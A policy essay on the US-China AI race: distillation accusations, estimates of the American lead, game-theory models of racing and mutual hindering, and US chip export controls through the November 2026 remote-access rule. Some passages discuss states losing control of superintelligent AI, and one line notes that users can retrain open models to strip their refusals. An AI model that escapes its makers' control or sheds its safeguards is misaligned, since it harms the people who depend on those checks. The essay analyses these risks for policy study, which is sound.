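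American companies have closed accounts and blocked suspicious requests to protect their products. The September advisory also recommends that they subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. This comes much closer to stalling than refusing to answer does, because altered answers may make the rival's model worse instead of just withholding help. They may also harm ordinary customers who are wrongly suspected, and The Next Web objects that these customers would have no way to know their answers had been altered.

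Bessent warned in July that sanctions and a place on the Entity List would be "on the table" for distillation that amounts to theft. The Entity List is the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in June that the existing export controls did not cover mass distillation. In April a House committee had already advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act to fill this gap. The bill would give the government 180 days to identify the companies responsible, put them on a public list and let officials vote on adding them to the Entity List. It would also allow, but not require, the president to freeze their assets.

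Just Security sees this discretion as leverage, because the president could spare companies that stopped and gave "verifiable commitments". But the leverage would work better if the evidence came first, because without an agreed test, an accused company can't reliably prove that it has stopped, and an innocent one can't clear its name.

The companies' own defences may already be slowing China. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites people who told Reuters that the defences helped to delay Zhipu's next flagship model and slowed Moonshot, which has turned to distilling models from Google and Meta. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the defences to delay mainly the smaller updates between flagships, because those updates depend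 more on post-training. If the reports are right, they are better evidence of dependence than any count of exchanges, because a developer that didn't need American models' answers would lose little without them. But the sources are anonymous, and both companies were also worried about losing access to foreign chips.

### How large the lead is

Estimates of the American lead seem to contradict one another. Qian notes that the Capabilities Index from the research institute Epoch AI, which combines scores from many tests, has consistently shown China well behind. 80,000 Hours puts the lag at six and a half months, also based on dozens of tests. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* reports that a US Commerce Department analysis in May put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. Stanford University's AI Index, however, gives a gap of only 2.7%, which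 makes the two countries seem almost level.

A model can score only slightly lower than its rival and still be half a year behind. Suppose the best American model is rated 1,500 on a scale like the one used for chess players, and the best Chinese model is rated 1,460. The American model is 2.7% ahead. That 40-point difference means people would prefer its answer in about 56 of 100 comparisons, so many users would barely notice the difference. If the best American model was rated 1,460 six months ago, the Chinese model is six months behind. If American models had instead taken two years to gain those 40 points, the Chinese model would be two years behind with the same difference in score.

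The percentage is also somewhat arbitrary, because only differences between ratings matter on this kind of scale. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing any prediction. The lag in months is much more useful for judging how long a rival needs to catch up.

A country can also trail overall and lead at a particular task. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that in a blind test in July, developers preferred Kimi K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding, or building the part of a website that users see. China's Ministry of Commerce rightly cites front-end coding among the country's successes. But K3 generally trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in Moonshot's own tests, so the blind test result is compatible with an overall American lead.

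Many people who describe the gap have an interest in its size. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wants to sell China more chips and has said that it is "nanoseconds behind". Anthropic wants tighter export controls and argues that people wrongly take China's rapid progress as proof that the controls have failed. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *On Kimi K3* that some commentators very much want Chinese open models to catch up, because they believe in open models or would like to see OpenAI and Anthropic fall.

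This is the easiest of the disputes to settle. A neutral laboratory could write new questions, keep them secret so that nobody could train on them, and publish the scores and how many months the trailing side is behind. Anyone can already download and test Chinese open-weight models. American developers would have to give the laboratory access to theirs, and the laboratory could not test models that either side kept secret.

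Even an agreed estimate of the US lead might not change policy much, because a small lead and a large one can both be treated as reasons to hold China back. David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Someone who thought the lead was two years could say that the controls were working and should stay.

### What people do with a rival's models

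Governments restrict each other's models partly because they fear the models will harm their own citizens and companies. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government devices early in 2025 on security grounds. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list, now 188 names long, of companies that it believes aid China's military. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a listed company can still do business in the United States, but the listing damages its reputation and may lead to further restrictions. A House committee has urged American companies to stop dealing with any company on the list. Alibaba said the listing had "no basis in fact or law" and sought legal redress, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

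A ban makes more sense for an app than for a model that people can download. When a civil servant types a secret into DeepSeek's app, the text goes to the company's servers. If her ministry runs DeepSeek's open weights on its own computers, it can keep the text there. The ministry may still worry about bias or hidden flaws, but it can look for those itself. Bans also hurt domestic firms. China's Ministry of Commerce points out that nearly 200 American start-ups have asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models.

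Chinese law requires developers to suppress certain speech, so the political bias of Chinese models is not seriously in doubt. Anthropic claims that DeepSeek used Claude to write "censorship-safe" answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid such subjects. Kratsios, quoted by ASIS International, complains that distillers can undo the mechanisms that keep American models "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". A neutral tester could find out which models censor what by asking American and Chinese models the same thousand political questions, in English and Chinese, and counting the refusals and false statements. The results would not settle whether models should censor those subjects.

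The claim that a rival's models serve cyberattacks is more serious. Bessent blames Chinese models for such attacks, while Chinese officials fear that Anthropic's Mythos model could be used to attack their country. Both fears are reasonable, because a model that finds flaws in software can help whoever has it. But an attack that uses a Chinese model such as Kimi K3 is not necessarily a Chinese attack, because anyone can download the model, including criminals in the United States.

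Anthropic adds that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that make Claude refuse to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. If so, accusations of copying are also about safety. But users can retrain any open model to drop its refusals, whether or not its developer copied anyone. Independent tests of what each model will help with, and shared technical records of real attacks, would show which complaints are well founded. Without them, nobody can disprove either government's claim that a ban or sanction is self-defence.

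### Who would get the gains

Suppose American developers got several years ahead and their AI began to cure diseases and run factories. The models would be in data centres under American law, and the profits would go first to their owners and the US Treasury. China could buy access only if Washington and the companies allowed it. If Chinese developers were ahead instead, the United States would depend in the same way on companies that answer to the Communist Party.

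The leading country could promise to share its AI. Chris Lehane of OpenAI has proposed a global system of AI governance that might include China, and Beijing speaks of AI that benefits the whole world. Whether a rival can believe such promises depends on what the leading country could later take back. It can end paid access overnight but can't recall weights that others have already downloaded, so an open release is the most credible form of sharing today. Even then, the leading country can keep its next model to itself, and a country without enough chips can't make much use of the model it has.

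Chinese developers have given away more than American ones, which is some evidence that China would share, but giving models away also suits their business. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* notes that open weights can spread Kimi K3 far beyond Moonshot's computers and help it compete. A company that gives its model away while it is behind may well stop once it is ahead. Some Americans don't want such sharing anyway. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has warned that a world dominated by open models could end in "full AI communism".

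Beijing has also shown that it could restrict the open release of Chinese models. In October 2026 it proposed 40 additions to its list of controlled technologies, many of them in AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 14 that would be banned from export and 26 that would require licences. Companies must already register exports of these technologies while officials consider comments on the draft. It is still unclear what would count as exporting a model, so open releases may continue. But foreign governments that plan to rely on free Chinese models now have to allow for the possibility that exporting them will require a licence.

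No test can settle this dispute, because it concerns what a state will do once it no longer needs anyone's goodwill. An agreement could make a promise to share somewhat more believable by delivering benefits early, for instance by giving the follower model weights and computing power at each stage. The follower could then see if the leader broke its word before the lead became very large. But it would still have to trust the leader afterwards. This is a form of the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side can't guarantee that it will keep its word once it is stronger. A follower that expects to get little has a reason to slow the leader while it still can. The leader has a similar reason to slow the follower, because if the follower overtook it, the leader would have to depend on the follower's promises.

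## Why two racing states each gain by hindering the other

Whether a government should slow its rival depends partly on what it expects the rival to do. Researchers usually study such problems with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that affect one another. A game has players, the choices open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers for how good each outcome is for each player. Researchers then look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which no player would do better by changing only its own, although the outcome can still be bad for everyone.

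In most game models of the AI race, a state can go faster or more carefully, but it can't hinder its rival. These models still show where the pressure to race comes from, and hindering is easy to add to them.

### Models in which a state controls only its own speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, set by chance between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 minus its *enmity* if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. At an enmity of 1, a rival's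 success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Teams take more risks when enmity is higher and when skimping on safety gains them more ground. More surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can also raise the risk. Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2. By the model's formulas, there is no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability, even its own. The risk is one in three if each team knows only its own capability, and five in twelve (42%) if both know everything. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to skimp on safety to catch up, and a strong team that sees a rival close behind could lose its lead by taking many precautions. A team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning and doesn't want to spoil a victory with a dangerous AI. When both teams know everything, halving the enmity cuts the risk from 42% to 23%.

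In this model, no team can lower another's capability. If the leader could, it would have a defensible reason to do so, because when capabilities are public, the winner's safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up. A leader that widened its lead could take more precautions. But the runner-up can't retaliate in this model, so the model can't show whether hindering a rival would make the race safer.

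*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race between two states over many rounds. In every round, each state has the same fixed chance of reaching the next of three levels of knowledge about a technology. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. More power improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both states. At the highest knowledge level, the technology is safe. The winner gets a payoff of 0, the loser gets minus its enmity, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. Enmity is always below 1, so each state would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

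In this model, a state that has fallen behind can be more dangerous than one that is level with its rival. If enmity is high and the trailing state has a fair chance of winning with what it already has, it will deploy technology it barely understands. If it has little chance, it waits. Mild stalling could therefore make a patient rival desperate, while severe stalling could make it give up.

Safety research can also backfire. In one example with low enmity, the states hold back the most powerful versions of their AI while these carry a risk of disaster above about 20%. Once research cuts that risk below about 17%, both states deploy them at every stage, which raises the overall danger.

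Neither state can slow the other in this model, because the rate at which they learn is fixed. Stafford and colleagues do ask whether third countries should help one racer or hinder its rival, but they think reducing the enmity between the racers may be more effective. In their model, enmity never makes the race safer. Cutting a rival off from technology is unlikely to reduce that enmity.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), uses a simpler game. Two countries are racing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that neglects precautions. The first to develop AGI gets a benefit *A*, and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even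 chance of being first. A country that stays at baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

A country that accelerates against a cautious rival gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), before counting the danger. If this gain is more than *c*, both countries accelerate whatever the other does. They end up with the same even chance as before, plus the danger. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player's best choice leads to a result that both like less than mutual cooperation. If the gain is less than *c*, mutual caution is also stable, although a country that expects its rival to accelerate will still accelerate too.

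Suppose coming first is worth 10 points, coming second is worth 2, and a cautious country has a one in four chance of beating a faster rival. If both countries are cautious, each can expect 6 points. If the danger of accelerating takes away 1 point, a country that accelerates alone can expect 7, so both accelerate and each can expect only 5. If the danger takes away 3 points, a country that accelerates alone can expect only 5, so caution can last.

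In this game too, a country affects its rival only through its own speed. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result would change if the country in second place could benefit from the leader's work, as Chinese developers do today.

### Adding the choice to hinder

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players who can sabotage each other. Cooperation would give them the most economic growth, but in the single-round game the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that arrive with AGI breakthroughs, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation begin to appear only when he adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse or AI that doesn't do what its makers intended.

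An invented example shows why hindering is tempting. Two equally strong states, North and South, each decide whether to hinder the other's AI this year. A state that hinders gains 3 from a better position against its rival and loses 1 in trade. The victim loses 4. North's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | South refrains | South hinders |
|---|---|---|
| **North refrains** | 0, 0 | −4, 2 |
| **North hinders** | 2, −4 | −2, −2 |

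If South refrains, North gets 0 by refraining too and 2 by hindering. If South hinders, North gets −4 by refraining and −2 by hindering back. North is 2 better off hindering whatever South does, so in game theory terms hindering *dominates* refraining. South reasons the same way, so both hinder and get −2, although both could have had 0 by refraining.

The two states hinder each other even if neither is hostile or misinformed. North would hinder South even if it knew for certain that South meant to leave it alone.

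One can think of the victim's loss of 4 as 3 for ground lost to its rival and 1 for the delay in AI's benefits. When both states hinder, the ground they gain and lose cancels out, and each is left with the lost trade and the delay. Someone who thinks AI is advancing dangerously fast may not see the delay as a loss. If the delay were worth 2 to each state instead of being a loss of 1, mutual hindering would give each of them 1, which is better than leaving each other alone. Whether mutual stalling is a tragedy depends on whether slower AI is bad, which can't be determined from the game.

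### Restraint when the game repeats

The United States and China repeatedly choose whether to hinder each other. Suppose North and South face this choice every year, with no known end. Each refrains until the other hinders it, then hinders the other every year after that.

If North keeps to this, it gets 0 every year. If it breaks the peace, it gets 2 now and −2 in every later year. Suppose each year counts half as much to North as the year before. Its later losses then add up to 2 × (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 2, which exactly cancels the gain. If each year counts 80% as much as the year before, the losses add up to 8 and hindering is a mistake. At 40%, they add up to about 1.3 and hindering pays. In general, if each year counts for a fraction *d* of the year before, the losses come to 2*d*/(1 − *d*). They are at least 2 whenever *d* is at least one half, so restraint can last if next year matters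 at least half as much as this one.

Most governments probably care about next year more than that. But a round here lasts until retaliation hurts, so if North's breach wouldn't harm it for five years, the next round is five years away.

Repeated play makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, since hindering each other every year is also an equilibrium. Under a rule of permanent retaliation, the United States and China could never stop hindering each other, because Washington has restricted chip exports since 2022. They would need a punishment that ends. If North and South answered a breach with two years of mutual hindering and then made peace, the threat would deter a breach only if each state valued the next year at least about 62% as much as the current one, and a one-year punishment would never be enough.

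The example may make restraint look easier than it is, because each year starts afresh. In a real race, one year's gains may carry over and leave the state that fell behind less able to retaliate the next year. Repetition can then encourage hindering, as it does in Root's model.

### What breaks restraint

A state can only retaliate against what it notices. Suppose each act of hindering has a one in four chance of being detected. The expected punishment is then a quarter as large, and a state will hold back only if it values the next round at least 80% as much as this one. If the chance is one in ten, the threshold rises to about 91%. A government publishes its export controls, so the victim knows about them at once. A cyberattack that spoils a training run is much harder to recognise, as are the subtly altered answers that American agencies want developers to give suspected distillers.

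A state may also retaliate for something that never happened, because it wrongly suspects that a failed training run was sabotaged or that a proposal for joint rules is a trick. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the Communist Party would make sure nobody in China obeyed such rules, and that "slowing everyone else down" is to China's advantage. If a state's policy is to retaliate permanently, one such suspicion is enough to end restraint, whether or not it is correct.

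Restraint also fails if one side can't do the other enough harm. Suppose South's hindering does North only 1 of harm instead of 4. When both hinder, North gets 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, which is better than the 0 it gets from mutual restraint. Nothing South threatens to do in this game can persuade North to stop. If South could do 3 of harm, restraint would be possible as long as the next round counted at least two-thirds as much as this one. If South could do only 2 or less, restraint would be impossible. A weaker state therefore has a good reason to acquire ways of hurting its rival, such as control over minerals, even if it would prefer never to use them.

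Finally, there has to be a next round. If both states know which round is the last, neither has anything to lose by hindering the other in it, so both will, whatever happened before. Restraint in the second-to-last round then earns no reward, so both will hinder in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

Restraint can break down even if neither state knows when the race will end. Suppose there is a 50% chance each year that one side wins for good. A state that values next year at 90% of this year will then act as if it counted for only 45%, which is too little to sustain restraint. The prize makes restraint even harder, because hindering a rival just before the finish may decide who wins. The same fear of a permanent shift in power appears in the bargaining model of war.

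Abraham and colleagues add this feature to their game. In each round, AGI may arrive and end play, and until then each country earns something from ordinary AI. In one version, each country sticks to one pace throughout. With the earlier illustrative numbers and a danger cost of 1, if the chance of AGI is 10% per round, mutual caution in this version is stable as long as it earns each country 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, the difference has to be more than 1. People who doubt that any lead in AI would be final therefore have more reason to be hopeful about restraint.

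### When the danger falls on both

Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. Suppose that hindering by either state adds a danger like this, which lowers each state's payoff by 3. If North hinders while South refrains, North now gets 2 − 3 = −1, which is worse than the 0 it would get by refraining too. But if South hinders, North gets −5 by hindering back and −7 by refraining. Both states now prefer mutual restraint, but each will refrain only if it trusts the other to do so. This *trust dilemma* has the same structure as the stag hunt in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*.

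A shared danger discourages rival states from hindering each other only if hindering makes the danger worse. If the danger comes from one state's AI, for example because that state might lose control of it, slowing that state down could make both safer. The danger is then an extra reason to hinder, unless both states agree to stop building such AI.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, examines when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. Two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium. In the paper's model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. A state that pauses is slower but runs no such risk. A safe victory is worth 1, and losing to a safe rival is worth less. If the winner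 loses control, both states suffer a loss of *C*.

Suppose two equally capable states compete for a prize that goes entirely to the winner, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning. A state that races alone raises its chance to 82%. By the paper's formulas, that gain is worth the risk if *C* is below about 1.6, so both states race. Above about 8.9, a state does best to pause even if its rival races. Between these thresholds, the states are in a trust dilemma. With twice as much uncertainty, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners improves a state's chances less.

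Suppose instead that the states are unequal, so that the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, and that the harm from losing control is set at 2.5. The leader pauses whatever the laggard does, since it will probably win anyway. The laggard races, because the leader's pause raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The leader therefore has a strong motive to slow the laggard down, which would make its own pause less risky. But the model doesn't include that option, so it doesn't cover how the laggard would respond.

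"Pause" is also a little misleading here, because the states that pause in this model still finish the race, and one of them still wins safely. A real moratorium might last for decades without producing a winner, and a government might value that outcome quite differently. No one knows what *C* is for Washington or Beijing, either. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm of losing control is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the government safety institutes founded since 2023. These are evidence that more people are worried, but not that either government considers the danger large enough to give up the chance of winning.

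Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, try to avoid this difficulty by starting from what supporters of an American race already believe. Those supporters think that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. If they are right, Katzke and Futerman argue, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack it. Washington could escape this danger in only three ways:

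- China might not realise what was at stake, but then there would be no Chinese project to race against.
- Washington might keep its project secret, which is unlikely when it needs enormous data centres.
- China might expect to win the race itself, but this would mean a very close race with no time to spare for safety.

If the American project survived, its builders would still have to control the AI they made. A decisive advantage requires AI to improve too fast for anyone to catch up, which is also when it would be hardest to control. If the builders kept control, the few people in charge would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of the United States, which could end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

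Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. The other numbers in their table fit the argument only if a state that races alone gets 2 and the one that held back gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least about 11% likely to do the same, so inspections could be far from perfect and still work. But this threshold depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 8, the state would need to be about 33% confident that its rival would hold back, and if it were 9.9, about 91%.

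The paper's example shows how much trust matters. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build one. Reliable evidence that China was holding back could change that decision.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that faster AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable. If she is right, the shared danger of racing gives states less reason to hold back than Katzke and Futerman suppose.

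### Are states really single players?

All these models treat a state as one rational player, but Roussel and colleagues concede that many smaller games go on inside each country. An American president's party wants to win the next election, for instance, and may choose policies that are bad for the country in the long run. In the example of North and South, the table leaves out two such domestic effects. Chip companies would bear most of the lost trade and would lobby against the policy, while politicians might win votes by looking tough. A president with two years left in office may also care much less about the next decade than the country does, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

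Katzke and Futerman argue for restraint by assuming that states are rational. The case for racing relies on the same assumption to predict that China will race too, so anyone who rejects the assumption to avoid the argument for restraint also loses that prediction. This is a good reply, but it only works against people who argue for racing in those terms, and it doesn't show that real governments would hold back.

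A more general reply is that the models only require leaders to respond roughly to the incentives described, however they reach their decisions. This is more plausible for hindering than for restraint. A government in North's position gains by hindering South no matter what South does, so it needs little foresight to choose to hinder. But to keep a bargain going, it has to notice breaches, judge them correctly and care about losses that may come under the next government.

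## Denying chips and computing power: the American export controls

The United States hinders Chinese AI mainly through export controls. They cover AI chips, the machines and memory needed to make them and, since November 2026, computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export controls. A supplier of a controlled item must ask BIS for a licence, and the answer depends heavily on the review policy. Officials refuse under a presumption of denial unless the applicant has a very good reason, but they may well approve under case-by-case review. The government can therefore tighten or loosen the controls a great deal by changing the review policy, without changing the list of controlled chips.

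BIS says the controls of 2022 and 2023 are meant to restrict China's ability to buy and make chips "critical for military advantage". The next round, in December 2024, had a broader aim. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes that aim as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry.

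### What the rules cover

BIS decides which chips to control mainly by their *total processing performance* (TPP). A chip's TPP is twice the number of multiply-and-add steps it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The doubling counts each step as two operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, does about 990 trillion steps per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 2 × 8, or 15,800. On 16-bit numbers it does half as many steps per second, so the TPP is the same.

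A data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more needs an export licence for China. Some weaker chips need one too, if they pack a lot of performance into each square millimetre. Otherwise a buyer could replace one restricted chip with several small ones.

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but Taiwan's TSMC makes most of them. Washington controls them through the *foreign direct product rule*, under which it claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so the rule covers almost all advanced chips, even when neither the maker nor the buyer is American. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) needs an American licence before it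 can deliver chips to certain Chinese designers on the Entity List.

That list had about 3,400 names in September 2025, roughly 1,100 of them Chinese, according to Reuters' *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries*. Listed companies could often avoid the restrictions by buying through subsidiaries, so that month BIS extended the restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed companies. Less than two months later, after trade talks with Beijing, BIS suspended the extension until 10 November 2026 (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). Washington is evidently willing to give up some of its security rules in trade negotiations, at least temporarily.

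The controls on chipmaking machines depend on other countries because, although American companies make many of the tools, a modern factory also needs some from the Netherlands' ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. In October 2023, BIS added equipment for making certain chips below 16 nanometres to the controls, apparently to match new Dutch and Japanese restrictions, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* notes.

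Allied support was only partly voluntary. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*, an analysis of the December 2024 rules, recounts that Washington had earlier claimed authority over advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, if they had any American content. It did so to get the Netherlands to cooperate. In December 2024 it made a similar claim to many other tools, even if the only American content was a single chip in the plant that made them. It exempted countries that imposed equivalent controls themselves. Japanese and Dutch companies could therefore keep dealing with their own licensing offices, while South Korean and Singaporean companies had to apply to Washington until their governments adopted equivalent controls.

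Chipmaking machines also need spare parts and visits from the manufacturer's engineers. American negotiators have pressed allies to stop this servicing in China because they think Chinese factories would produce far fewer usable chips without it.

### From October 2022 to the H200

New rules have tended to close gaps in earlier ones. The rules of October 2022 restricted chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that were nearly as powerful but had slower connections. A year later, BIS replaced the connection-speed test with one based on performance per square millimetre. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries through which chips might reach China. Nvidia then designed the H20, a weaker chip that stayed within the new limits.

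In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, to its controls and put 140 more companies on the Entity List, including most of China's leading makers of chipmaking equipment. Chinese buyers had used the previous two years to stock up. Rhodium Group found that the average price of the lithography systems China imported rose by more than 200% between early 2022 and early 2024, while the price of ASML's comparable machines rose by only about 20% worldwide, because Chinese factories were mostly buying more advanced models. The surge levelled off in 2024, after the Dutch and Japanese restrictions took hold, which suggests that tool controls work better when all the suppliers take part.

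In January 2025, the Biden administration took its last major step, the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, capped the number most countries could buy and controlled the export of some model weights for the first time. Companies had until 15 May to comply. That month, the Trump administration told officials not to enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*).

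Trump's policy on China changed direction several times. In April 2025 his administration began requiring licences for the H20, after China had already bought almost $18 billion worth. It lifted the ban in July, and in August it announced that Nvidia and its competitor AMD could sell in China if they paid the US government 15% of the proceeds, according to AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate over Intensifying AI Race Rages* (2025).

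In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for a class of chips that includes the H200. The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, over three times the licensing limit. Among other conditions, the rule's text in the Federal Register (2026) limits shipments of a chip to China to half of what American customers receive and requires the buyer to screen out unauthorised remote users. The government's share of the revenue rose to 25%.

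These payments are hard to reconcile with the official purpose, because giving the US Treasury a quarter of the price does not make a chip less useful to the Chinese army. The volume cap makes more sense if the aim is a comfortable American lead, because it would let China's supply grow only in proportion to America's. Few H200s reached China, mainly because Beijing discouraged their purchase, and by late November 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling them there.

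### Why Chinese companies could rent what they couldn't buy

For years BIS advised companies that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Chinese developers could therefore legally rent chips in Malaysia. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that Washington may have left this gap open on purpose. American companies kept the customers, American officials could see some of what Chinese developers were doing, and the government kept leverage it could use later.

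In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS explicit power over remote access, but the Senate did not pass it. American officials have also suspected Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia, of smuggling chips.

The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, took effect on 19 November. In its announcement, BIS (2026) says the rule should stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through "data centers in third countries". It also describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely disclaim authorship of their own regulations, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes the phrase as a sign that the government was divided.

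### What the November rule requires

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 *aggregate TPP* to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the total processing performance (TPP) of all the chips concerned. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese.

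Several provisions make the limit harder to avoid:

- BIS adds up the computing power across linked data centres, meaning sites that share work over a network, so an operator can't simply divide a large cluster between two buildings.
- The rule also covers customers that use the chips to train or supply models for Chinese companies, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out.
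- A supplier "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability. If a data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, unless the supplier can resolve the doubt before the sale.

The rule also applies to chips that left the United States long ago. If a data centre in Japan starts renting more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. Data centres that were already above the limit when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that shipments already in transit could proceed under the old rules for 30 days under certain conditions. BIS is accepting comments on the interim rule until 19 January.

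Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because BIS thinks the risk of diversion there is unusually high. Recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. This exemption gives American cloud companies in Malaysia a considerable advantage over Malaysian ones, and may help American business as much as it helps security.

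The rule also closes another route. Since January 2025, foundries have had to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. They now have fewer ways to do so when the designer is Chinese or from one of the five countries, according to National Law Review.

Under one exception, a data centre may exceed the limit if it provides the computing power only for a commercial recommender system, such as the software that chooses which video or product to show next. The system must not generate new content, and the supplier must report the arrangement. This exception probably matters a good deal to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, though a regulator may find it hard to check from outside what the chips are doing.

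The larger exception is for chips in American data centres. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that these chips have never been exported, so the rule doesn't cover them. It therefore doesn't stop a Chinese company that can no longer rent 2,000 chips in Johor from renting them in Virginia. The exception makes more sense if Washington wants to watch what Chinese developers do and be able to disconnect them, as well as to deny China computing power.

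The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale observes that BIS had urged Congress to pass the remote-access bill, which suggests that BIS doubted its authority to act without it. BIS also claims that a 2023 regulation already required a licence whenever a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It invites companies that broke this requirement to report themselves, though many of them had relied on BIS's advice that renting out computing power was legal.

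### How much computing power the limit allows

BIS doesn't translate the threshold into hardware, but National Law Review does:

| Nvidia hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB300 rack of 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

In 2025, four Chinese engineers rented about 300 servers in Malaysia. If each server held the usual eight H100-class chips, the total would be about three times the new limit.

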